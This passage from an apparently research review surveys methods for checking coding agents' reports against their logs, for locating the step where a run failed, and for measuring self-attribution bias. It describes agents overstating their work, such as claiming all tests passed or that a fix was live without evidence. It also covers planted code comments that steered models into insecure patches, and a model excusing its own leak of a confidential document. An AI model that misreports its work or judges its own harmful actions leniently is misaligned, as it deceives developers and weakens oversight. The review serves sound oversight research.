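Yang and colleagues compared two ways of finding false claims in a report, both using GPT-6 Astra. One was to ask the model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The other, FaithDetector, splits the report into claims, compares each with the record using the categories above, and returns a verdict with its evidence and reasons.

Both methods received the same reports and the same trajectories, cut off at the point where the agent delivered its report. Neither received the developer's later complaints. The researchers labelled 2,356 claims from 409 reports themselves and scored both methods against those labels.

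Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. For every 100 unfaithful claims, the number of false alarms is

$$100 \times \text{recall} \times \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right).$$

| | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Precision | 78.75% | 90.93% |
| Caught, per 100 unfaithful claims | 60 | 87 |
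| Missed | 40 | 13 |
| False alarms | 16 | 9 |

At the published rates, there would be roughly 390 sound claims alongside these 100, so FaithDetector would wrongly flag about one sound claim in 45.

Both methods had the same record, so the structured one must have made better use of it. Going through every claim probably helped, since a model given an open-ended request can stop after finding a few problems. The list of known error types may also have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

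In one report, an agent said a list used infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the plain request turned up no clear problem in the agent's summary.

FaithDetector could also be too strict. An agent reported that the command `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The file was missing beforehand, the command succeeded, and `npm install` normally creates it. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had listed the folder afterwards.

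The same team developed the categories, the labels and the detector, so they may share some errors. The reports came from SWE-chat, whose users may not be typical.

The most important limitation for an agent that checks itself is that FaithDetector was a separate checker reading finished reports. Yang and colleagues did not give its findings to an agent that was still working, so they don't know whether the agent would correct its report, repair its work or dispute the findings. They suggest testing this and measuring the interruptions and delay it causes.

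### Linking claims to their evidence

A checker may also fail because it can't find the right entry. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent* with an agent that does scientific research and saves each query, result and version of its code in a structured record. They took 50 claims from the agent's report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and had an auditing model look for the altered ones.

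The auditor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.268 with the report alone and 0.965 with the structured record.

The same auditing model did less well on records from two other research agents, even though those records often contained the evidence it needed. One altered report gave a data coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was in another file, which the data summary only pointed to. Another altered report left out the original warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated a model on the same data. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

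*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns an agent's session into a graph that links claims to their evidence. A program first copies the transcript and divides it into trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups these records into evidence nodes. One node might hold a command with its output, and another a file or a plot. The model also groups the nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting, editing or validating.

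Labelled arrows, called edges, connect the nodes. An action *uses* one file and *produces* another, a change is *checked_by* a test, and a result *supports* a claim. Part of the graph for the web-shop run might look like this:

```
edit to pricing.py       --checked_by-->  pytest: 52 passed
pytest: 52 passed        --supports-->    "All 52 tests pass"
linter: last line only   --supports-->    "The linter is clean"  (?)
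(no evidence)                             "The fix is live"
```

A reviewer starts at a claim and follows the arrows back to the original output without reading the whole session. The claim that the fix is live has no arrow leading to it. Kim and colleagues suggest that later versions should highlight claims that have no arrow.

In one example, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its first tests passed. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. In its closing message, the agent mentioned one passing run. The graph showed the two rounds of testing separately, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

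The web-shop graph has the question mark because its arrows can be wrong. A program produces the trace records by fixed rules, but a model chooses the groups and the arrows. If the model draws a *supports* arrow from the linter's last line to "The linter is clean", it repeats the agent's mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original entries one click away and treat the graph as an aid to review. They demonstrate it on two sessions but don't measure how accurate the arrows are, or whether reviewers who use the graph catch more errors.

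There is better evidence that linked records make claims easier to check. Wang and colleagues built a research system that links its claims to source passages, versions of the design and experimental results. Their first audit left 7.2% of this system's items undecided, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for three other systems. Each system made different claims, so the links may not explain the whole gap. The main benefit was that fewer claims lacked evidence. The rate of confirmed mismatches was low throughout the first audit, and the linked system did not always have the lowest rate.

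### Attaching evidence as each claim is written

LEDGER reconstructs the links from the transcript, but an agent can instead supply them as it writes, as in NabaOS. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supply these links when it uses tools such as a text reader and a calculator to answer questions about images.

For each sentence of its answer, the model names the tool call it relied on, copies the relevant evidence and states whether the sentence quotes that evidence, compresses it (shortens it faithfully) or infers something from it. In the web-shop report, the model would cite step 7 for "All 52 tests pass" and label it a near-quotation. It would cite step 8 for "The linter is clean" and label it an inference, so a checker knows to use judgment there.

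A verifier then asks whether the cited call exists, whether the evidence really came from it, and whether it supports the sentence in the stated way. If citation $j$ of sentence $i$ passes all three checks, $v_{ij}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. During training, the model's traceability score is

$$R_{\text{trace}} = C\prod_i\prod_j v_{ij},$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Because the score is a product, one bad citation reduces it to zero, and the model then earns nothing even for a correct answer.

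After learning from worked examples, the model scored 77.53% on traceability. Further training with this reward raised its score to 93.61%, and the model also answered more questions correctly.

The answers were short, averaging 2.4 sentences and 2.56 citations. An all-or-nothing rule is much harsher on a long report. If each citation has a 97% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with three citations passes 91% of the time and a report with twenty passes only 54%. Coding agents would probably need a score that gives credit for each sound claim.

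Long runs are also harder to trace. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust (2026)* points out that an agent may summarise evidence, store it in memory or pass it to another agent before using it in a claim, and describes reliable tracing through these changes as an open problem. If the harness has compacted the history, a citation should therefore point to the original output on disk, not to the summary.

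### Rewriting the report

Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. For the plugin that hung, they suggest reporting the 19-millisecond result, noting that the test used a stand-in, and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

Some claims need only a partial correction. One agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the necessary code. A good correction keeps the claim about the other six and flags the unfinished one. To discourage vagueness, Yang and colleagues propose testing evaluators with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. The work should earn the same credit each time, and only the score for reporting should change.

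Before finishing, the checker should also read through the record for important omissions, which a check that starts from the report's claims can't find.

The web-shop agent wrote:

> I fixed the rounding everywhere. All 52 tests pass, the linter is clean, and the fix is live and healthy.

A vague correction would be safe but of little use:

> I made some changes to the rounding, which may need further checks.

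A faithful one keeps the results and marks their limits:

> I changed the rounding in `pricing.py` and `invoice.py`, and all 52 tests pass on commit `b41`. I searched only for `round(`, so I may have missed code that rounds in other ways. The linter ran, but I kept only the last line of its output and can't tell whether it found errors. I pushed `b41`, but when I checked, the site was healthy and still running the previous commit, `a90`.

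The developer now knows that the tests are done, and that the agent still has to search more widely, rerun the linter with its full output and confirm that `b41` has reached the live site.

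## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Suppose the web-shop developer runs the wider search and finds a third file, `receipt.py`. It prints prices to two decimal places, so it rounds them without calling `round`, and customers' receipts still don't match their invoices. The task has failed, and the developer wants to know which step caused the failure.

The run went wrong at step 1, when the agent searched only for `round(` and treated the two files it found as the full list. Every command succeeded, both edits were sound and all 52 tests passed, so nothing in the log looks wrong. A program could easily extract every failed command from the log, but it would miss this step.

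### The decisive step

Researchers call this task failure attribution. Many of them use a definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people labelled the agent and step at fault. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) restate it in *TRAJDEBUG*, calling an error decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with everything before it unchanged. The decisive step is the earliest one with such an error.

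Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the trajectory that would follow from correcting step $t$. For a failed run, the decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

A wider search at step 7 would also have saved the web-shop run, so the definition has to specify the earliest step. But taken literally, this definition would pick the first step of almost any run, because an agent could always have started with the right fix. Qi and colleagues therefore also required annotators to find an explicit mistake at the step, such as a conflict with the instructions or with an earlier tool output.

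Researchers disagree about which step to blame when the agents could still have caught a mistake. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the second agent, because the run was recoverable until the check failed. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one Who&When run, they found that the agents recovered from the labelled mistake by switching tools, but the run became unrecoverable later, when an agent invented a file path.

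The usual measure is step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact labelled step. Identifying the step just before or after it does not count as correct.

Failed runs contain many mistakes that do not cause the failure. Qi and colleagues had three people mark the errors in 50 failed runs and kept the 381 that all three had found, or 7.6 per run. Agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that were not decisive, and another 7% did no harm. In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

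### Reading the record whole, in order or by halves

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) compared ways of searching a long record. Its benchmark, RootSE, was built from 102 failed coding runs. The runs averaged 52 steps of about 5,600 characters each, and tool outputs made up three quarters of the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the task, the trajectory, the code of the failing test and its error message, and had to name the decisive step.

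The model was right in 24.5% of runs when it read the whole trajectory at once and in 22.6% when it read one step at a time. It was right in only 11.8% when it searched by halves, repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining steps contained the error.

Halving is efficient when each choice is reliable, but one wrong choice permanently discards the half that contains the faulty step. A 52-step run needs about six choices. If a model made each choice correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would find the faulty step in $0.7^6 \approx 12\%$ of runs.

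TrajAudit shortens the record without deleting anything. A program keeps tool outputs that contain a code patch or a word such as "fail", "exception" or "traceback". It collapses every other output into a short marker, which the investigating model can open on demand. Before the search, a model reads the failing test and its error message and suggests which phase of the work probably went wrong.

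This method found the exact step in 52.0% of runs and used less than half the tokens that reading step by step did. Accuracy fell to 38.2% without the folding and to 34.3% without the preliminary diagnosis.

The keyword rule handles quiet errors poorly. The web-shop agent's search results contain no patch and no failure word, so TrajAudit would probably fold the output from the decisive step. The investigator would see the search command but not its results, and have to suspect that the search was too narrow.

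### Following dependencies backwards

An error can make many later steps look wrong, even if each was a reasonable response to what came before. FALAT (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate the source of an error from the steps that only carried it forward.

First, a model uses the instructions, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer to work out how the task should go. It does not see the intermediate steps yet, because the later steps of a failed run can be consistent with an early mistake. The model then summarises the run at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.

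Next, FALAT labels how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error or have no effect on it. FALAT labels a result a "dead end" if nothing later uses it. In the web-shop run, the edits at steps 3 and 4 build on the search at step 1, so FALAT would trace any blame for the missing file back to the search. If a later step had found `receipt.py` and fixed it, FALAT would drop the search from its list of suspicious steps.

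The model ranks the remaining candidates and, for each of the top three, judges whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. FALAT does not rerun anything to test this judgment. Finally, the model compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

FALAT's best accuracy on Who&When was 46.0% for the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams and 29.1% for the 58 runs by hand-designed teams. With GPT-5.4 Mini, removing the relationship labels lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on the first group and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the second.

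### AgentRx on a short failed run

AgentRx writes rules and tests each step against them. It derives some rules once, from the tool descriptions and any policy the agent must follow. It derives others as it goes through the trajectory, from the task and what has happened so far. Each rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies to a step, and an assertion that the step must satisfy. Ordinary code checks simple assertions, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks those that need interpretation.

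Barke and colleagues describe an agent that fetched a product's details and reported "11 available T-shirt options", which the tool's output contradicted. The run below is an invented example based on that mistake. A shop manager asks an agent to count the T-shirt options in stock and put the number on the product page.

| Step | Action | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request product details without a product ID | Error: ID missing |
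| 2 | List the products | T-shirt: ID 97 |
| 3 | Request details for product 97 | 12 options, 10 marked available |
| 4 | Tell the manager that 11 options are available | (none) |
| 5 | Write "11 options in stock" on the page | Page updated |

At step 1, AgentRx applies the tool description's rule that a request for details must include an ID. The agent breaks this rule, but it breaks none at steps 2 and 3.

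At step 4, AgentRx applies a rule that it could write only after seeing step 3. The rule requires any stated number of available options to equal the number marked available in the output. It applies here because the message states that 11 options are available, but the output marks only 10, so the check fails. It fails again at step 5, where the agent puts the 11 on the page.

AgentRx now has a log of three violations, each with its evidence. A language model reads this log alongside the trajectory and chooses the decisive step. The first violation did no lasting damage because the agent found the ID at step 2. At step 5, the agent copied its mistake from step 4. The model should therefore choose step 4 and classify the error as a misinterpretation of tool output, one of AgentRx's nine categories.

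With GPT-5 as the judge, the list of violations raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on 39 failed customer-service runs. On 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that handles web and file tasks, adding the violations and a checklist of error types raised step accuracy from 32.6% to about 36%. The gain was also small on a set of runs with a median length of three steps, where the judge alone scored 80%.

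A true violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, an agent planned its next steps as if a PDF had downloaded, when it had not. AgentRx's checks highlighted a content filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51, and the judge identified the filter as the cause. In another run, a query failed because a server endpoint was faulty, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written the query.

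### How often current methods find the step

Qi and colleagues published the broadest comparison in August 2026, covering 869 failed runs from seven datasets. They labelled two of the datasets themselves, including 86 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding tasks. Those 86 runs averaged 120 steps. The researchers gave the models each trajectory and told them it had failed, but did not provide a correct solution or test details.

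The TRAJDEBUG method flags an error only if it can quote both the faulty statement and the text it contradicts. It groups repeated signs of the same error, then excludes errors that had no visible effect on the outcome. It also excludes errors the agent repaired, unless the repair took more than half of the run, since that may have left too little time to finish.

In one 49-step run, an airline customer wanted changes to a booking within a $200 budget. At step 13, the agent forgot a $30 insurance fee. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy required the same cabin for the whole booking. Several payments then failed, and the agent handed the customer to a human. TRAJDEBUG found nine errors, kept four as candidates and chose step 25, as the annotators had. Correcting the fee error at step 13 would not have made the upgrade possible.

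Its scores appear below beside those of seven models that received a plain request to find the step.

| Measure | Plain request, range over seven models | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step, average of seven datasets | 20–31% | 34.1% |
| Exact step, SWE-Bench Pro | 7–17% | 24.4% |
| Labelled step or up to three steps earlier, average of seven datasets | 40–44% | 50.2% |
| Labelled step or up to three steps earlier, SWE-Bench Pro | 13–26% | 34.9% |

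The looser measure is reasonable if the aim is to step in before the damage is done. On the exact measure, even the best method was wrong in about three quarters of the long coding runs.

TRAJDEBUG ran on an open-weight Qwen model, which scored 25.7% on average with a plain request. TRAJDEBUG used 40 times as many tokens as that request. Taking the most common of 40 answers to the plain request used a similar number of tokens and scored 29.6%, so the extra computation explains only part of TRAJDEBUG's gain.

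The comparison may understate what the models can do with a plain request. The researchers cut each step to 2,048 characters and limited each trajectory to 16,384 tokens, which leaves about 137 tokens per step in a 120-step run. Allowing more characters per step didn't help, but they report no test with a higher overall limit. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer the newest.

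A method's lead over a plain request can disappear when the request goes to a better model. Rafi and colleagues compared FALAT with plain requests to older models, the best of which scored 38.8% on the automatically assembled teams. Qi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request on the same runs, and it scored 46.8%, slightly above FALAT's best result. AgentRx did not transfer well. Running on the Qwen model, it averaged 23.1% across the seven datasets, less than the same model scored with a plain request.

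TrajAudit's 52.0% on RootSE doesn't prove that it is better than TRAJDEBUG, because TrajAudit had the failing test and its error message. RootSE also includes only runs with exactly one failing test, which makes the cause easier to isolate.

Accuracy also improves when the record includes each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs in a benchmark called TraceElephant, with the full input to each agent as well as its output. An investigating agent that was given the task's correct answer found the decisive step in 17% of runs from the outputs alone and in 30% from the complete record. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised this to 33%. Without the correct answer, it found the step in 26% of runs from the complete record and in 28% when it could also rerun the system.

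### Whether a better location helps the retry

Finding the decisive step is useful if it helps the agent succeed next time. Qi and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on customer-service tasks and 100 coding tasks. After each failure, a second model diagnosed the run and wrote advice. GLM-5.1 then tried the task again with that advice in its instructions.

To isolate the effect of the location, the researchers used the same advice writer in both conditions and changed only whether it received the step from a plain request or the one from TRAJDEBUG.

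| Share of tasks solved | Airline service | Retail service | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 78.0% | 84.2% | 72.0% |
| After advice based on the plainly requested step | 86.0% | 90.4% | 78.0% |
| After advice based on TRAJDEBUG's step | 88.0% | 93.0% | 80.0% |

The error location from TRAJDEBUG added 2 to 2.6 percentage points. Of the 28 coding tasks that failed at first, GLM-5.1 solved six after the plain diagnosis and eight after TRAJDEBUG's. Results improved in all three settings, but a difference of two coding tasks could easily be chance.

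The larger rise from the first attempt to the second is harder to interpret, because a second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck and the researchers report no condition in which GLM-5.1 tried again without advice. They also retried only the runs they knew had failed, so the retries couldn't turn any successes into failures. An agent in real use may not know that its run has failed, just as it may not have the answer key used in the self-correction experiments.

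### Benchmarks that reward a guess

A high step accuracy is impressive only if a simple guess would score much lower. Two audits in October 2026 showed that simple guesses do not always score much lower.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step as the one where the run went wrong, without reading the run. The rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs that they had built from the benchmark τ-bench. No other method they tested on these sets beat it.

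This happened because of how the researchers had labelled the runs. Most of these agents failed by stopping too early. Such a run contains no harmful action, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. Some judges chose an earlier cause instead. When the researchers explained the convention to one judge, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, so most of its apparent errors there had come from using a different definition.

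The researchers also used replay to count the failures in which a step made success impossible. After each change the agent had made, they checked whether the actions that correctly complete the task could still produce the right database. Some change made that impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). By this test, the web-shop run has no decisive step, because searching for `round(` changed no files and the agent could have fixed `receipt.py` at any time.

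Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the score of the best position-based guess:

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the accuracy of method $f$ and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever works best. A method that scored 80% where the last step is right 96% of the time would have a lift of −16 points.

The problem is much smaller on Who&When. Always naming the last step scores 12% on the hand-designed teams, and always naming the first scores 16% on the automatically assembled ones. FALAT scores 29.1% and 46.0% on the same two groups, well above those guesses, so it must be using some of the content of the runs.

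In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found a different flaw in Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark. Its creators produced failures by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt to cause a mistake at one step, then letting the run continue. They therefore know where every error is, but this method also leaves traces.

Two of the benchmark's text-based agent systems record the agent's reasoning. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier to score each step's reasoning without seeing any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system, ALFAgent, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other. The classifier could not check a step against the instructions or earlier outputs, so it must have relied on the wording of the planted errors.

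An even simpler shortcut worked on ALFAgent. The resumed run stored no reasoning after the planted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

To see whether judges relied on this, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. Models they had trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% before the change and lost 31 to 99 points after it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on those labels, scored only 57% to 59% before the change but lost at most 9 points. The trained models would therefore have been far less useful on an ordinary log.

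Planted errors also inflate the scores of simple methods on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes them with failures that agents made on their own. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier scored 65.7% on planted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural failures, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. The results on natural failures are more relevant to a developer investigating a real failure.

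### Restarting from successive points

Instead of asking a reader where a run went wrong, researchers can restart it from one step after another and count how often the agent still succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of a partial run as

$$V(h_t)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and the agent continues with whatever remains of its step limit. The drop at step $t$ is $\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$. In a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, because the value ends at zero. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

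Suppose the web-shop run had ended with the first report, at step 6, and someone had restarted the agent ten times from each point. These results are invented.

| Restart after | Successes out of 10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 6 | |
| 1. Search for `round(` | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2. Read `pricing.py` | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Edit `pricing.py` | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4. Edit `invoice.py` | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Run the rounding tests | 1 | 0 |
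| 6. Write the report | 0 | 0.1 |

The narrow search lowered the success rate from 0.6 to 0.2, so it is the decisive step. The agent could still recover after it, since it found the third file in two of ten restarts.

Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed coding runs by a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. They chose tasks that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts, because the chance of success can't drop on a task it never solves. To restart a run, they replayed its commands in a fresh environment and checked that the outputs and changed files matched the originals. They then gave the agent its own message history up to that point and let it continue. They began with eight restarts at regular intervals, then searched within the largest drops and used up to 32 restarts on each side.

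The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, and the agent was usually only reading something at that step. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class. Of 32 restarts from before that search, 9 succeeded, while no restarts from after it did.

The researchers also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read each run and find the first mistake. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the decisive step. The researchers measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after 95 of the steps the models had chosen. At 64 of them, the chance did not fall. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

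The models still did better than random guessing. The steps that the GPT-6 models chose, with one step on either side, accounted for 16% of the lost chance of success, compared with 4% for a random step. A person with a software background also often chose harmless steps. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 measured steps that the person chose.

To check RootSE's labels, Wang and colleagues replaced each of 30 labelled steps with a corrected version and resumed the agent, which then succeeded every time. This shows that correcting the labelled step was enough, whereas the restarts measure how much the original step reduced the chance of success. Both results can hold, because a corrected step can give the agent a diagnosis that it would not have reached by itself, and that might make a run succeed even from a point where its chances had not changed.

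Restarting runs to find the faulty step also has limits. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so asking for one decisive step was misleading. Even the full procedure found the same step again in only about a quarter of simulated repeats and came within three steps in about half. Part of a late drop can also come from the agent having fewer steps left. The procedure averaged 331 restarts per run, and it works only where a program can restore the earlier state and test whether the agent succeeded.

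Shen and colleagues put more trust in the point of no return, the earliest step from which they could be confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the decisive step. They also calculated when starting over would be worth more than continuing. Starting over at that point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while starting over at the step a model had picked lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

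A developer with one failed run will rarely restart it 331 times. Reading the record can still narrow the search to a few suspect steps, and restarting the run a few times before and after each one could catch a confident wrong answer with fewer restarts. But when Shen and colleagues simulated a search that tested a model's chosen step first, it saved little because that step was rarely the right one.

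### Agents diagnosing their own runs

The web-shop agent could diagnose its own run, or the developer could give the log to another model. None of these experiments compares the two approaches by having the same model diagnose both its own failures and another agent's from the same kind of record.

In the repair experiment, a Qwen model diagnosed GLM-5.1's runs, even in a comparison condition called "self-reflection". GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced some of the SWE-Bench Pro runs that they later judged, but Qi and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy on those runs separately. The published step accuracies therefore can't show whether agents are worse at finding their own mistakes because of self-attribution bias, a tendency to judge one's own work more leniently.

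## Choosing who reads the record

The web-shop developer has a log and a report that may not match it. Five readers could compare them:

- the agent, in the same reply in which it finishes the work
- the agent, when the developer asks a follow-up question
- the same model in a fresh context, a new session that contains only the material to check
- a different model
- an ordinary program

The agent has the most information about the run and is the easiest reviewer to consult. To test whether it judges its own work fairly, researchers can keep the work the same and change only where that work appears in the conversation.

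### The same patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch (a change to the code) for a real bug report, and the project's tests showed whether the patch worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness in one of three formats. In the same-turn format, it wrote the patch and the rating in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

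The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, here the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. These are the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
| The model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| The same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 |

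The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches and still scored 0.99 when they were presented as its own earlier reply. In this experiment, the format did harm only when the model had actually written the patch.

A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of patches written by others will therefore overrate it, much as positional shortcuts inflated scores on the failure-attribution benchmarks. The pattern varied between tasks, though, and some ratings of the risk of computer-use actions still shifted when the models had not generated those actions.

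The researchers also planted fake maintainer notes in code comments to steer models into writing insecure patches. They kept the patches where the model had followed the planted comment, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

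Merely telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. In new conversations, ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias either. The researchers suggest moving the transcript and the action into a new context to fix it.

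Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not study long runs or compacted histories. Their models also had to judge whether a patch was good, which is harder than looking up how many tests ran.

### Mistakes already in the conversation

A model may also be slower to correct a mistake when it appears in the model's own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's answer, then counted how often the model still reached the right result. If $p_{\text{user}}$ and $p_{\text{own}}$ are the two success rates, the self-correction blind spot is

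$$1-\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{user}}}.$$

If a model recovered from 80 of 100 mistakes in users' messages but from only 28 of the same 100 in its own answers, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop from 80 to 28. Fourteen open-weight models without built-in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

That average comes from planted mistakes. In the revised version of the study, Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

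Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better on mistakes in their own answers. The large figure therefore applies to non-reasoning models and planted errors. In those older models, adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the gap. Tsui traces the gap to training examples in which models almost never correct themselves. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too, but they asked models to judge finished work, whereas Tsui measured whether a model corrected itself while answering.

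Past mistakes can also lead to new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored only whether the next addition was right, so an inherited wrong total did not count against the model. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

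Larger models were still vulnerable to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) still describes the effect as independent of model size and absent when reasoning is switched on.

Sinha and colleagues also tried telling models to recheck their totals, with mixed results. Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Removing older turns worked better, but it suits only tasks that don't depend on those turns.

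The evidence from agents is rougher. The researchers read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective.

### What 5,851 sessions show about reports

An agent that writes a closing report is also a reader of its own record, since the tool outputs are usually still in its context. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the record such reports contain, using 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat with 355,942 tool calls. They split each report into claims and matched each claim to at most one logged action. For a log $L$ and a report $R$, omission is

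$$\text{Om}(L,R)=1-\frac{\text{actions in } L \text{ that a claim in } R \text{ matches}}{\text{all actions in } L}.$$

The first web-shop report mentions three of the five actions (two edits and a test run), so its omission is $1-3/5=0.4$. The false phrase "full test suite" doesn't change this score, because omission depends only on which actions a report mentions, not on whether it describes them correctly.

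Omission averaged 0.906 in the real sessions, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports omit so much largely because they are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if each claim matched a different action, the report would omit 93% of the log. Few developers want to hear about every file search, so 0.906 is not a rate of misreporting.

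A report gives little idea of how the agent worked. When a model tried to list the kinds of action in a session from the report alone, its average F1 score against the log was 0.20. The reports' omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The second measure, called repair, asks whether a report resembles the plan more than the work. The researchers reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of six action types, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. $\text{LCS}(A,B)$ is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both $A$ and $B$ in the same order, with gaps allowed. Repair is then

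$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|}-\frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests.

| | Sequence | Overlap with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | 2 of 2 |
| Log | READ, READ, WRITE | 1 of 2 |
| Report | WRITE, EXECUTE | |

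Repair is $1-0.5=0.5$, so the report is closer to the plan. The web-shop report scores zero despite its false claim, because running 14 tests and running all 52 both count as EXECUTE.

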